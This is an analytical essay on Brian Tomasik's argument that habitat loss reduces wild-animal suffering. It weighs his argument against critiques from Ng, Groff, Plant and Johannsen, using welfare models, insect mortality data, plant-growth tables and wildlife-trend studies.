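# Does Habitat Destruction Reduce Wild-Animal Suffering? Brian Tomasik's Argument and Its Critics

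## What does Tomasik argue?

Wild-animal suffering is the suffering of animals in nature from hunger, disease, cold, injury, parasites and predators. Faria (2016), in *Why we should not postpone awareness of wild animal suffering*, observes that until recently few people saw it as a moral problem. People nevertheless affect it on a large scale, since clearing a forest or draining a swamp changes how many animals live there. Animal advocates commonly count such losses as harms to animals, and many animal-protection organisations work to conserve habitat. The American essayist Brian Tomasik disagrees. Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, argued that most wild animals have net-negative lives, meaning lives that contain more suffering than enjoyment overall. Habitat loss reduces the number of such lives, so he thinks people should generally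 encourage it.

Tomasik worked as a software engineer at Microsoft until 2013, when he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. He writes from the standpoint of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Much of the biology in his argument comes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who rejects Tomasik's conclusion.

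### Counting the offspring

*Towards Welfare Biology* (Ng, 1995) proposed a new science, welfare biology, to study how well or badly animals fare, including wild ones. Ng defined an animal's welfare as its enjoyment minus its suffering. If f(t) is how good or bad the animal feels at time t, with zero as neutral, its lifetime welfare is the integral of f(t) from birth to death, which is the area above the neutral line minus the area below it. A life is net-negative if this total is less than zero. Ng wanted welfare biologists to find out which species can have welfare, whether their welfare is positive or negative, and how people could raise it.

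To judge whether welfare in nature is positive or negative, Tomasik looked at how many offspring animals have. Suppose that a pair of fish produces 1,000 young over a lifetime and that the population is stable. On average, two of the young survive to breed, replacing their parents, and 998 do not. Real broods can be far larger. By Ng's figures, a bullfrog produces 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a single reproductive season, and a common scallop produces 2 million. Biologists have traditionally used the term r-strategists for animals that have very many offspring, most of which die young. Most fish and insects are r-strategists, and so are many small mammals. K-strategists, such as elephants and humans, have few offspring and invest more in each.

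For the 1,000 young fish to have positive welfare in total, each of the two survivors would need a surplus of enjoyment over suffering more than 499 times as large as the average deficit among the 998 that die young. This calculation applies only if the short lives contain more suffering than enjoyment, and an egg or larva that dies before it can feel anything experiences neither.

Horta and Tomasik developed this reasoning. Tomasik put the first version of *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* online in 2009 under the pen name Alan Dawrst. Horta (2010), in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, credited Ng and "Dawrst" with showing that reproductive strategies are crucial to the question. He considered a million Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine, each laying 2 million eggs, and assumed that one egg in ten becomes a young fish, that there is a one-in-ten chance that young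 fish are sentient, and that each suffers for only ten seconds before it dies. The expected total is 200 billion seconds, or more than 6,300 years, of suffering each time the cod breed. Horta counts males as egg-layers, but halving the result hardly weakens his point. In the journal version of his essay, Tomasik (2015) added that the adults of small species live a few years at most, and often only weeks or months, which leaves little time for enjoyment to outweigh a painful death.

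The letters r and K come from the Verhulst equation for population growth, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where N is the number of animals, r is the rate at which they multiply when nothing limits them, and K is the largest population the environment can maintain. Horta admits that sorting species by these letters is a simplification, because many animals combine the two strategies. Some ecologists object to the scheme itself. One objection in Oikos' *Zombie ideas in ecology* is that raising r while K stays the same also makes each additional animal reduce the population's growth by more, which is not what people usually mean when they call a species r-selected. These problems don't affect the count of survivors, which requires only a roughly stable population and a figure for the number of young.

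### The 2016 essay

In 2016 the journal *Animal Sentience* published Ng's article *How Welfare Biology and Commonsense May Help to Reduce Animal Suffering* and invited responses. Most of Ng's practical proposals concerned farmed animals, but he also wrote that considering animal welfare strengthens the case for conservation. Tomasik wrote his essay in February 2016 as a commentary on this article and submitted it to the journal, which did not publish it. Ng still answered it there, in his reply to the seventeen commentaries that the journal had published. He cited it under a title that had "destruction" where Tomasik's title now has "loss".

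The argument has five steps:

1. Most wild animals born are small and short-lived, and their lives are net-negative.
2. People cannot improve those lives much, because the animals are far too many to look after.
3. Habitat loss reduces the number of such animals born for decades afterwards.
4. The suffering that this prevents outweighs the suffering that the destruction causes.
5. The possibility that wild animals will have happy lives in the distant future does not tip the balance.

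Tomasik concludes that people who give significant weight to preventing suffering, or who are pessimistic about the future, should tend to favour habitat loss. A classical utilitarian, who counts enjoyment and suffering equally, can therefore reach the same conclusion if they are pessimistic about the future.

The essay's title could be true even if most wild animals had good lives. Happy animals also suffer at times, so having fewer animals means less suffering, as long as the reduction lasts long enough to outweigh the pain caused by clearing the habitat. Tomasik needs the claim that most wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness to answer people who also value enjoyment. They could otherwise object that destroying a forest prevents more happiness than misery.

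He hedges that claim ("probably, in my view") and supports it mainly with quotations from Ng. Tomasik reports Ng as saying that natural ecosystems are "not too far from the maximization of miseries", but Ng wrote those words about the number of eggs that natural selection favours. Ng also made the statement conditional on the young that die having negative welfare, though he went on to argue that they probably do. Tomasik also quotes Ng's formal result that evolution produces more suffering than enjoyment. Groff and Ng have since corrected that result, and the correction supports a somewhat less pessimistic view of nature.

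The other quotation is Ng's remark that reducing the number of miserable individuals would raise overall welfare, other things being equal. Tomasik reads this as support for having fewer wild animals, but the method Ng had in mind was lowering birth rates. In his example, an animal that lives to breed has a welfare of +2 and one that dies early has −1. If a parent has ten young and three survive, the brood's total is 6 − 7 = −1. If it has five and two survive, the total is 4 − 3 = +1. Fewer young die for each one that survives, so the same species goes from net suffering to net enjoyment. In the standard model of competing species that Ng used, the population need not end up smaller. Ng thought this was far beyond present science, but he had already described a way to reduce the number of miserable lives while keeping the habitat. He and Tomasik differ at Tomasik's second step.

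Tomasik argues that if most of the sentience in nature belongs to small mammals, fish and insects, feeding programmes and veterinary care could reach only a small fraction of it. The remaining option is to reduce the number of these animals. He writes that the clearest ways people do this are by decreasing plant growth and eliminating wilderness altogether.

Tomasik acknowledges that burning a rainforest or covering a swamp with buildings usually causes severe suffering in the short run. He accepts this because clearing the land kills animals that would nearly all have died before long anyway, but prevents decades of descendants. If a population renews itself once a year, keeping the land bare for thirty years prevents thirty generations. Tomasik does not estimate how much suffering clearing causes or prevents, so the fourth step depends on the length of the period and on the assumption that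 the land stays bare.

He also allows for exceptions. Climate change will turn some land into desert but may make some deserts greener, and fishing can increase the numbers of smaller creatures that the caught fish would have eaten. Each policy therefore needs its own analysis. Based on reported declines in wildlife, he judges that human activity prevents more wild-animal suffering than it causes overall. He suspects that meat production, especially beef, may also reduce this suffering on balance.

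### Ng's case for waiting

Ng agrees with Tomasik that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment among wild animals. In an interview with Carpendale (2015), *Welfare Biology as an Extension of Biology*, he put the probability at more than 50%. He also said that if animals' net suffering exceeds humanity's net welfare, as he suspects, and nothing could ever change this, destroying the whole world would be better. He opposes destruction because he believes that people will eventually be able to help wild animals.

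One commentator, Daniel Dorado, asked Ng why we should preserve ecosystems if only feelings matter and most animal feeling is bad. In *Utilitarianism generalized to include animals*, Ng (2016) granted the point and explained that he supports conservation because he is optimistic about the future. Economic, scientific and moral advances could give most animals positive welfare, and though these advances may be far off, he expects them to last much longer than the bad period before them. He added that environmental disruption threatens the survival of humanity, whose welfare he takes to be largely positive.

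Ng had also called in 1995 for "extreme caution" before people do anything that may disturb the biosphere, but caution alone gives his position little support. Faria, who wants research on helping wild animals and does not argue for destroying habitat, points out that long-term ecological repercussions are good or bad for animals only through their effects on the animals' well-being. If the present state is as bad as Ng believes, a disturbance might as easily improve it as make it worse. Ng's position therefore has to rest mostly on the hope that people will help wild animals in the future.

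An invented example shows when that hope is enough to justify waiting. Suppose a forest will produce one unit of net suffering a year for 200 years, after which a new technology might turn this into one unit of net happiness a year for 10,000 years. If people would clear the forest at that point if the technology hadn't arrived, a classical utilitarian should wait if the chance of its arriving is above 2%. If they would leave the forest standing and the suffering would continue for the same 10,000 years, the chance has to be above 51%. So Ng needs either considerable confidence in the technology or some reason to think that later generations would destroy the habitat if it never came.

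Tomasik replies that he doubts anyone could drastically improve the lives of most wild animals, especially small marine creatures and insects, without "god-like technology". He thinks it quite possible that wild-animal suffering will persist or grow. He adds that an artificial superintelligence able to micromanage the biosphere would probably make biological life irrelevant compared with the happiness and suffering of digital minds, which would not need the biosphere in the long run.

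His other answer is moral, and would apply even if the technology were likely. Many people accept the Asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create a miserable life but not bad to fail to create a happy one. Clearing the forest now prevents 200 years of miserable lives. It also prevents 10,000 years of happy ones, but on this view that is not bad. Someone could accept the Asymmetry and still hold that happy lives, once they exist, make up for miserable ones. Tomasik responds with a principle from the philosopher Clark Wolf, who holds that when people are suffering and others could remedy it, creating additional happy people to counterbalance their misery is not an appropriate response. Tomasik extends this principle to animals. Anyone who accepts both ideas has no reason to let the forest stand for the sake of later happiness, however likely that happiness is.

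Ng accepts neither. He regards pain and pleasure as equally important, and thinks pain deserves priority in practice only because it tends to cause further harm. But his arguments for this are directed at the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who holds that only pain matters morally. Ng compares a life with 100 units of pain and one of pleasure to a life with 101 units of pain and ten trillion of pleasure. Harnad would have to prefer the first, while Ng says that he and most people would choose the second without hesitation. A believer in the Asymmetry can agree with Ng about that choice, because it concerns what a single life should contain, not whether there is any reason to create happy lives. Ng also asks why, if only pain counted, the instant destruction of the world would not be best. A believer in the Asymmetry, unlike Harnad, can reply that it would kill beings who already exist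 and have good lives ahead of them.

### From habitat to plant growth

In a note now at the top of the essay, Tomasik writes that he meant "habitat" as a less technical term for primary productivity, or for the part of it that feeds sentient organisms. He now wishes he had written "net primary productivity" or "plant growth" in the title. Net primary productivity is the plant growth in an area per year, after the plants' own energy use. It limits how much animal life the area can feed, because animals feed on plants, directly or through other animals.

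Destroying a habitat often reduces plant growth too, as when a car park replaces a meadow. But a rancher who irrigates a pristine desert for cattle destroys the native habitat and makes more grow there than before, and nutrient pollution does something similar to a nutrient-poor lake. In such cases, Tomasik says, preserving the habitat probably reduces wild-animal suffering. Someone who follows his reasoning should therefore agree with conservationists about the desert and the lake but oppose them on the meadow.

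The corrected claim is that less plant growth of the kind that feeds sentient animals generally means less wild-animal suffering. This is easier to defend than the claim in the title, because food supply is more directly linked to animal numbers than habitat loss is. But it is less informative about habitat loss, whose effect now depends on whether the habitat is replaced by concrete, cropland, irrigated pasture or a plantation. Tomasik calls the desert and the lake exceptional, but he concedes in the same note that habitat loss does not always correlate closely with a fall in net primary productivity, and he gives no figure for how often it does.

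## Do most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy?

Tomasik bases his claim that most wild animals have net-negative lives on Ng's formal result, which turned out to be wrong, and on how young most animals die. The argument from early death doesn't depend on Ng's result, but it requires some way to compare the pain of dying with whatever the animal enjoyed beforehand.

### Ng's model

In his 1995 paper, Ng treated pleasure and pain as incentives. Animals that enjoy eating and suffer when they starve tend to do what keeps them alive. In principle, an animal could have the same incentive without suffering, if it enjoyed starving a little and eating a great deal. Ng made three assumptions that make this unlikely: both enjoyment and suffering use up energy and tissue, each additional unit of feeling uses more than the one before, and suffering uses about as much as enjoyment does.

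Suppose that a feeling uses resources equal to the square of its intensity, and that an animal needs a gap of 10 between how success and failure feel. Producing the whole gap through enjoyment uses 10² = 100 units. Splitting it into 5 of enjoyment and 5 of suffering uses 25 + 25 = 50. Natural selection favours the arrangement that uses fewer resources, so the animal suffers when it fails.

That sum has one failure for every success, but in most species failures far outnumber successes. Let n be the number of animals that fail to breed for each one that succeeds. The species then incurs the cost of suffering n times for each time it incurs the cost of enjoyment, so the most efficient arrangement has milder suffering and stronger enjoyment. In Ng's notation, a cost C_E produces enjoyment E and a cost C_S produces suffering S. Natural selection maximises E + S while the total cost, C_E + nC_S,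 stays fixed. At the maximum, nE′(C_E) = S′(C_S), where E′ and S′ are the rates at which enjoyment and suffering increase with cost. Ng saw an unexpected fairness between species in this result, because failure hurts less, relative to the pleasure of success, in species where it is more likely.

He still concluded that total suffering, nS, exceeds total enjoyment, E, whenever failures outnumber successes, a result he called the Buddhist Premise. He read this off a diagram in which suffering became milder as failures increased, but not by enough to offset the larger number of sufferers.

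### The correction

Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that the diagram had misled him. Whether suffering exceeds enjoyment depends on how steeply the resources a feeling uses rise with its intensity. The table applies their correction to one animal that breeds and four that fail to, and keeps the gap between success and failure at 10.

| Cost of a feeling | Enjoyment of the one that breeds | Suffering of each that fails | Total suffering |
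|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity cubed | 6.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Intensity squared | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Intensity to the power 4/3 | 9.8 | 0.15 | 0.6 |

All three rows satisfy Ng's original assumptions. Suffering is twice as great as enjoyment in the first row and equal to it in the second, while enjoyment is sixteen times as great as suffering in the third. The third row uses Groff and Ng's counterexample, in which E = n³S. Ng had required only that the function relating cost to feeling be concave, meaning that it flattens as cost rises. The conclusion follows if the square of that function is also concave, but this is a stronger condition, and Groff and Ng found no biological evidence on whether it holds.

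Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic curve, for which there is some indirect support. People find the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as noticeable as the difference between 100 and 110, and reported life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income. With this curve, the result depends on how many resources a species can devote to feelings. Enjoyment predominates if it has few, and suffering predominates if it has many. A higher failure rate can push the balance either way. Groff and Ng suggest that more resources might mean more intense experience, in which case the animals with the most vivid feelings would have the worst balance. That would count against Tomasik's view that the smallest animals are probably the worst off. But Groff and Ng aren't confident in this reading, since a larger animal may need more resources to produce the same feeling.

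They conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to favour either answer. In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, a blog post about the paper, Groff (2019) warns that the original and corrected models are both probably deeply flawed, so it would be a mistake to treat the correction as evidence that wild animals have good lives. He also suspects that the old result influenced many people who never read the proof, because writings on wild-animal suffering often cite several sources that all cite Ng's paper.

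Tomasik's essay still quotes the uncorrected result because he last changed it substantially in April 2017, two years before the correction. That quotation no longer supports his view, so his remaining argument is the one from early death.

### Six minutes in twenty-five years

Tomasik made that argument most fully in 2015. Under the corrected model, though, natural selection may have made failure less painful in species where nearly every animal fails, so it is less clear how much early deaths hurt. Tomasik's partial answer was that once an animal is certain to die, its feelings can't affect how many offspring it leaves, so natural selection doesn't limit its pain. That seems right about the final minutes, but an animal can only feel as much pain as its nervous system can produce, and the model is about the resources needed to build that system.

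The philosopher Michael Plant (2016), in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, objected more directly that Tomasik pays too much attention to deaths. Tomasik had quoted a description of a lioness suffocating a zebra, which takes five or six minutes. Plant pointed out that a zebra can live for 25 years, or about 13,140,000 minutes. If its life is otherwise pleasant on balance, each of the six minutes of dying would have to be about 2,190,000 times as bad as an average minute is good to cancel out the rest. (Excluding eight hours of sleep a day, the figure is 1,460,000.) Plant finds it hard to believe that dying could be that bad.

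Plant's calculation works for zebras, but very few wild animals live for 25 years. If an insect lives for three days and takes an hour to die, it has 71 hours of life before that. Its dying would cancel out the good in those hours if each minute of dying were 71 times as bad as an average earlier minute was good. Being eaten alive could easily be that much worse than nibbling a leaf is pleasant. If the same insect dies in one minute, the ratio rises to 4,319 to 1. Plant did consider a shorter life, of 1.15 years with an hour of dying, and got a ratio of about 10,000 to 1. He said that working through a range of cases would not advance the analysis, but I think the analysis here depends mostly on those cases.

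For a long-lived animal like the zebra, the answer depends on what its ordinary days are like. Tomasik points to hunger, cold, disease and the constant need to watch for predators. He also cites experiments in which mice exposed for five minutes to a cat they could not escape still had trouble learning a maze about three weeks later. Plant replies that a list of hardships proves little. Aliens who noticed that people are often ill, bored, grieving or stuck in traffic might conclude that human lives are miserable, but they would be leaving out everything people enjoy.

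The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that wild animals can have good lives. According to Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives*, they argue that many predators kill quickly and that shock may numb the pain of an injury. They also doubt that prey animals live in continuous fear, because constant anxiety would not help them survive. The mouse experiments are compatible with this view, since they show that a bad encounter can do lasting harm but don't measure how often wild mice have one. Browning and Veit's case is most persuasive for animals that live long enough to feed, play and mate, and less persuasive for a fish that starves a few days after hatching.

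In *The Value of Wild Nature*, Palmer (2021) responds to the philosopher Kyle Johannsen, who holds that most wild animals lead miserable lives. She argues that this claim needs much more support than he gives it, and thinks that the pessimists in general have not produced enough evidence.

Plant also complains that Tomasik counts the suffering of prey but ignores the pleasure of predators. Several lions may share a zebra and enjoy it for hours. Plant grants that the zebra's suffering is probably more intense than a lion's pleasure during the kill, and that many animals die without feeding a predator. One commenter on his essay replied that a lion's enjoyment of its meals is already part of lions' ordinary happiness, so adding it separately would count it twice. That is correct if one adds up whole lives, but Plant's point applies when someone treats a single death as a pure loss.

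### Fact or moral choice?

Even a complete record of an animal's life would not show whether the life was net-negative, because someone would still have to decide how much pleasure makes up for how much pain. Plant thinks people can only guess at this. Tomasik had suggested that it would be better not to exist than to be born as an insect, but Plant replies that not wanting to be a rock star is no reason to think rock stars are unhappy. Comparing species is harder still. If a zebra's pleasure centre were a fifth of the size of a human's, nobody would know whether its greatest pleasure was a fifth as great. People can weigh two containers to settle which holds more water, but Plant sees no equivalent way to settle a disagreement about a zebra's pleasure.

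In a reply that Plant quotes at length, Tomasik says he doesn't believe there is an objective fact about how intense an experience is or how pleasures compare with pains. One could count how often neurons fire in the brain regions associated with pleasure, and do something similar for pain, but many other measures are possible, and he regards the choice between them as a moral one. On this view, a negative utilitarian (someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness) may just be using a different measure from everyone else.

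Plant replies that this gives up the original claim. If no fact settles how pleasure compares with pain, Tomasik cannot present it as a fact that nature contains more suffering than happiness. They came closer to agreeing in the comments, where Tomasik said that anyone making such a claim should state how they define happiness and suffering. Plant agreed that moral views might influence the choice of definition but insisted that the rest is a factual question.

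Plant is right about how the claim reads. Tomasik can restate it as the claim that most wild lives are net-negative if intense pain has the weight he gives it, but people who weigh pain differently need not accept that. How much the weighting matters depends on the animal. Suppose the three-day insect has a welfare of +1 in each of its 71 ordinary hours and −50 in the hour it spends dying. Its total is +21. Someone who counts suffering twice as heavily gets 71 − 100 = −29, so a modest change in weighting makes the insect's life net-negative. If a minute of the zebra's death is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary minute is good, suffering would have to count more than 2,000 times as heavily to make the zebra's life net-negative. A newly hatched fish that feels hunger and little else has a net-negative life on almost any weighting.

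Some suffering-focused views do more than give suffering extra weight. Magnus Vinding, a writer on suffering-focused ethics, denies that any amount of happiness can outweigh the very worst suffering. Someone who agrees with him could accept all of Plant's arithmetic and still think that a terrible enough death outweighs 25 pleasant years. Vinding commented under Groff's post that "suffering predominates" can mean that there is more suffering, that the suffering matters more, or that people have a stronger duty to prevent it. Groff replied that his paper with Ng concerned only the amounts.

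### Insects

Plant accuses Tomasik of a "bait and switch" for using the death of a zebra to make animal suffering vivid and then reaching his conclusion by counting insects, which may not be able to feel anything. Plant suspects that r-strategists in general have less capacity for feeling, since a species with thousands of young can rely on a few of them surviving through fixed responses.

Ng's 1995 paper offers a test for which species are conscious. Consciousness uses energy, so he argued that a species would keep it only if it helped the animals make choices. Species whose behaviour consists entirely of fixed responses are therefore probably not conscious. But the test is hard to apply, because conscious beings can also act mechanically. A goose that has begun rolling a stray egg back to her nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away, but Ng noted that he used to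 reach for the choke in his car and push it in just after seeing that it was already in. He left open whether insects pass the test.

Tomasik agrees that the question is unsettled, so he relies on expected value, the probability that insects suffer multiplied by how much they would suffer if they did. With about 10¹⁸ insects alive, even a small probability gives an enormous total, although he allows that feelings may be weaker in smaller brains. This reasoning shows that insects could matter a great deal, but not that their lives are bad, because a low probability of sentience reduces their expected enjoyment in the same proportion as their expected suffering. It also reduces how much insects count relative to larger animals, whose lives may be better.

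The same doubt applies to young fish. Tomasik cites the European Food Safety Authority, which reported in 2005 that most fish and amphibian larvae are poorly developed when they hatch but develop quickly afterwards. He concludes that a "nontrivial fraction" of the young of r-strategists may be conscious when they die.

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, argued about insects again in online forums in 2025 and 2026. Those who think that insects' lives are net-negative said that few people would accept an extra week of life if it ended in ten minutes of torture, and that an animal's behaviour as it dies is better evidence than an evolutionary model. Their opponents replied that this projects human psychology onto insects. A human has few children, so a serious injury harms their chances of reproducing more than any meal could improve them.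 An insect has only a tiny chance of breeding, so a single mating may be worth a high risk of losing a leg. Natural selection might therefore have given insects strong pleasures and weak pains. This hypothesis has the same weakness as Ng's model, since nobody knows how much of an animal's resources these feelings use. Strong pleasures would also do little for the many insects that die before they can experience them.

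Data on how insects die help more. The ecologist Kim Cuddington (2019) gathered figures on plant-eating insects in *Insect herbivores, life history and wild animal welfare*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. A ladybird can eat 20 to 60 aphids in an hour, so each aphid dies within a few minutes, while some spiders may take up to five hours over their prey. For an insect killed at three weeks old, dying would take up between 0.007% and 1% of its life. To outweigh the good in the rest of that life, a minute of dying would have to be about 100 times as bad as an ordinary minute is good if dying takes 1% of the insect's life, and about 15,000 times as bad if it takes 0.007%.

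The figure is much grimmer for the hosts of parasitoids, insects such as certain wasps whose young develop in or on another insect and eventually kill it. Some keep a caterpillar alive and feeding for about ten days, which Cuddington estimates is about 40% of its life if it dies at just over three weeks. If the caterpillar suffers throughout that time, it is hard to see how its life could be good on balance. But parasitoids can greatly alter their hosts' behaviour, and neither Cuddington nor Tomasik is sure that the caterpillar feels pain.

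Cuddington also found that insects in the wild are seldom short of food, and she thinks that most members of some groups, such as those that feed inside plants, may have very good lives. She stresses that insects vary enormously. In one set of species, the median lifetime number of eggs was 138, far below the thousands people often imagine. A commenter objected that the average matters more than the median. If two species have equally many mothers, but each mother lays 2 eggs in one species and 4,000 in the other, almost every young insect belongs to the second species. The commenter is right if the aim is to learn what most lives are like, and this makes the typical insect's prospects worse than the typical species' figures suggest.

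### What researchers could measure

To test the argument from early death, researchers would need to know when the young of common species become able to feel, how old they are when they die, and how long dying takes. Ecologists already record deaths by life stage. But when the same commenter asked Cuddington for insects' life expectancy at hatching, she had no general estimate, because it varies so much between species.

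Ordinary life is harder to assess. Ng suggested combining tests of what animals choose with signs of stress in their bodies and behaviour. Most existing work would give a lopsided picture because, according to a review quoted by Rethink Priorities, animal-welfare science has concentrated on negative experiences rather than positive ones. Groff and Ng would also like to know how feelings burden an animal. The burden might be the energy needed to make chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin, or a side effect such as distraction from danger. Knowing how it rises with the intensity of the feeling would show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

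None of these measurements would by itself show how much pleasure makes up for a given pain. Plant would start by asking people how good or bad they feel and looking for matching activity in their brains, though he is unsure how much this would reveal. Researchers would then have to apply the results to fish and insects, which cannot report how they feel and whose brains are very different from ours.

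## Does destroying habitat leave fewer animals to suffer?

If Tomasik is right that most wild animals have net-negative lives, clearing a habitat reduces suffering as long as fewer animals are born there and the lives of the rest don't get much worse. Tomasik expects fewer births wherever plant growth falls, because plant growth limits how much animal life an area can support.

### Plant growth by land type

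A textbook by Jackson and Jackson (2000) gives average net primary productivity for the main types of land. Pavement, where almost nothing grows, is added for comparison.

| Land type | Plant growth (tonnes per km² per year) |
|---|---|
| Tropical rainforest | 2,200 |
| Swamp and marsh | 2,000 |
| Temperate deciduous forest | 1,200 |
| Cropland | 650 |
| Temperate grassland | 600 |
| Desert and semi-desert | 90 |
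| Pavement | about 0 |

By these averages, plant growth falls by 70% when rainforest becomes cropland and by 46% when temperate forest does. Ploughing up grassland makes almost no difference. But the averages come from places with different climates. Rainforest grows fast partly because its climate is hot and wet, and a field that replaces it has much the same climate, so the real drop may be smaller. Estimates for forest and grassland also conflict. One estimate, based on measurements at 41 sites, is that productivity falls by 22% when forest becomes grassland. In Europe, though, grassland seems to grow about 70% more than forest, partly because farmers fertilise it.

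To get from plant growth to suffering, Tomasik assumes that animals eat a roughly constant share of plant growth, that their metabolism is proportional to what they eat, their sentience to their metabolism, and their suffering to their sentience. He offers this as a first approximation, but even the first assumption is doubtful. Plant-eating animals consume about 13% of plant growth on land and about 35% in water, and the share in individual ecosystems ranges from almost nothing to almost everything. Fungi and bacteria break down much of the rest. On cropland, people and livestock take a large part of the harvest, so a field probably feeds fewer wild animals than a meadow with the same plant growth.

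The same amount of food can feed one deer or a huge number of insects, which matters a great deal if the argument is about how many animals are born. Termite numbers, for example, don't closely follow plant growth. Termites are about as dense in moist savanna as in tropical rainforest, and temperate forest has only slightly more than half as many per square metre as temperate grassland. Clearing a temperate forest for pasture might therefore reduce plant growth but increase the number of termites.

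### Damage that adds animals

Irrigating a desert is the clearest exception to Tomasik's rule. If the irrigated land became as productive as average cropland, plant growth would rise about sevenfold. Cattle would eat some of the plants, but wild animals would still have more food than before unless the cattle ate nearly all of the increase.

Nutrient pollution may increase animal numbers even more, because fertiliser washing into a lake feeds algae, which small animals can eat more easily than wood or stems. The tiny animals that graze on algae in lakes eat three to four times as large a share of plant growth as grazing animals do on land. Severe pollution limits this increase because it can use up a lake's oxygen and kill its fish.

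Fishing can increase the number of animals without changing plant growth, so plant growth can't be used to predict this effect. If each large fish caught leaves alive many of the small, short-lived animals it would have eaten, the number of births could rise even though the sea produces no more food.

Johannsen shares much of Tomasik's pessimism about wild animals' lives, but he doubts that ordinary habitat destruction leaves fewer of them. In *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, he points out that r-strategists tend to be adaptable generalists, which can live in many kinds of place and sometimes increase when people disturb a habitat, citing a 2008 study of birds by Devictor and colleagues. He thinks only destruction that greatly reduces plant growth and the total mass of living things, such as turning land into desert, reliably reduces r-strategist populations. Evidence about birds can't show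 what happens to insects or soil animals, and an increase in some species doesn't mean an increase in the total. Still, Johannsen's point makes it risky to assume that damaging a habitat reduces the number of animals living there.

### How long until clearing pays off?

A formula can weigh the suffering that clearing causes against the suffering it prevents:

Suffering prevented = (b₀s₀ − b₁s₁)t − Nk

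Here b₀ and b₁ are the births per year before and after clearing, and s₀ and s₁ are the average net suffering per life before and after. The land stays cleared for t years. N is the number of animals living there when the clearing begins, and k is how much more each of them suffers than if the land had not been cleared.

A hypothetical forest has 10 million births a year, each leading to one unit of net suffering. Clearing it causes each of its 1 million resident animals 5 extra units of suffering, or 5 million in total. The table shows how long it takes to offset this added suffering under different hypothetical outcomes.

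| Births per year afterwards | Net suffering per life afterwards | Suffering prevented per year | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 1 | 6 million | 10 months |
| 4 million | 1.5 | 4 million | 15 months |
| 4 million | 2.5 | 0 | never |
| 9 million | 1 | 1 million | 5 years |
| 12 million | 1 | −2 million | never |

In the first row, the clearing prevents as much suffering as it causes within a year, and Tomasik's confidence about decades of prevented suffering looks reasonable. In the third row, births fall by 60% but each life is two and a half times as bad, so yearly suffering stays the same and nothing offsets the 5 million units of suffering from the clearing. In the fourth row, the clearing would also increase total suffering if the forest grew back after three years.

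It is unclear whether the remaining animals' lives would get worse. Animals tend to multiply until food or something else limits them, so hunger may be about as common in a poor habitat as in a rich one, which supports Tomasik's argument. But pollution could make deaths slower, and the species that move in may live and die quite differently from those they replace. If the new species are mostly insects that feel little, the average life could become less bad. Nobody has measured s₀ or s₁ for any real habitat, so the formula is most useful where b₁ is close to zero, as under a car park, because s₁ then hardly matters.

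### Have people reduced the number of wild animals?

Tomasik thinks people have prevented more wild-animal suffering than they have caused, and he bases this view on two reported declines. Vertebrate populations had halved on average in about 40 years, according to the 2014 edition of the Living Planet Index, and an index of invertebrates had fallen by 45% over a similar period.

WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives a newer and steeper figure for vertebrates, an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022. Researchers calculate this figure by taking a weighted geometric mean of the rates of change in 35,803 populations. As Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, it doesn't mean that 73% of wild vertebrates have disappeared. Half of these populations fell, 43% grew and 7% were stable. New data also shift the whole trend line from one edition to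 the next, so the change from "half" to 73% doesn't show how much wildlife has vanished since 2014.

The average can fall steeply even when the total number of animals rises. Suppose a rhino population falls from 100 to 1 while a mouse population grows from 1 million to 1.5 million. The rhinos are at 1% of their former number and the mice at 150%. The unweighted geometric mean of those two figures is about 12%, an average decline of 88%, yet there are almost half a million more animals than before. The rhinos' decline may well matter most to conservationists, but the mice matter far more for Tomasik's argument. The index also leaves out invertebrates, which make up most of the animals he is worried about.

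Studies that count all the individuals at a site are closer to what Tomasik needs. *Widespread declines of formerly common species reshape local assemblages over time* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combined 129 studies of 4,748 sites, each with at least ten years of records. It found no overall trend in the total number of individuals on land. There was moderate evidence that the total rose by 0.73% a year at sea, and weak evidence that it rose in fresh water. The marine increase fits what ecologists would expect when people remove top predators and their prey multiply. If it continued for 40 years, the sea would have about a third more individuals.

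The species that had been most common at the start declined steeply on land and at sea, while newcomers increased. So a place can lose much of what used to live there and still have as many animals. Species loss is an even poorer guide to the number of animals, since a rainforest contains many rare species whose extinction would hardly change the total. But ecologists probably seldom keep surveying a meadow after someone has built on it, so long-running surveys may miss the most complete kind of habitat destruction, which is the kind most likely to support Tomasik's claim.

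The best-known estimate for insects comes from van Klink, Bowler and colleagues, in *Meta-analysis reveals declines in terrestrial but increases in freshwater insect abundances*. They examined 166 long-term surveys covering 1,676 sites and found that insect abundance fell by an average of about 9% per decade on land and rose by about 11% per decade in fresh water. A decline of 9% per decade comes to 31% over 40 years, well below Tomasik's 45%. Critics have disputed the size of both trends, especially the freshwater increase.

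According to *Ecological dark matter* (Crocker 2026), declines in land insects are well documented where people have monitored them carefully, mainly in North America and, less consistently, in temperate Europe. In Germany, the mass of flying insects caught in traps fell by 76% over 27 years. Ecologists have hardly monitored the tropics, where most insect species live, but the few long-term records from there generally show declines too.

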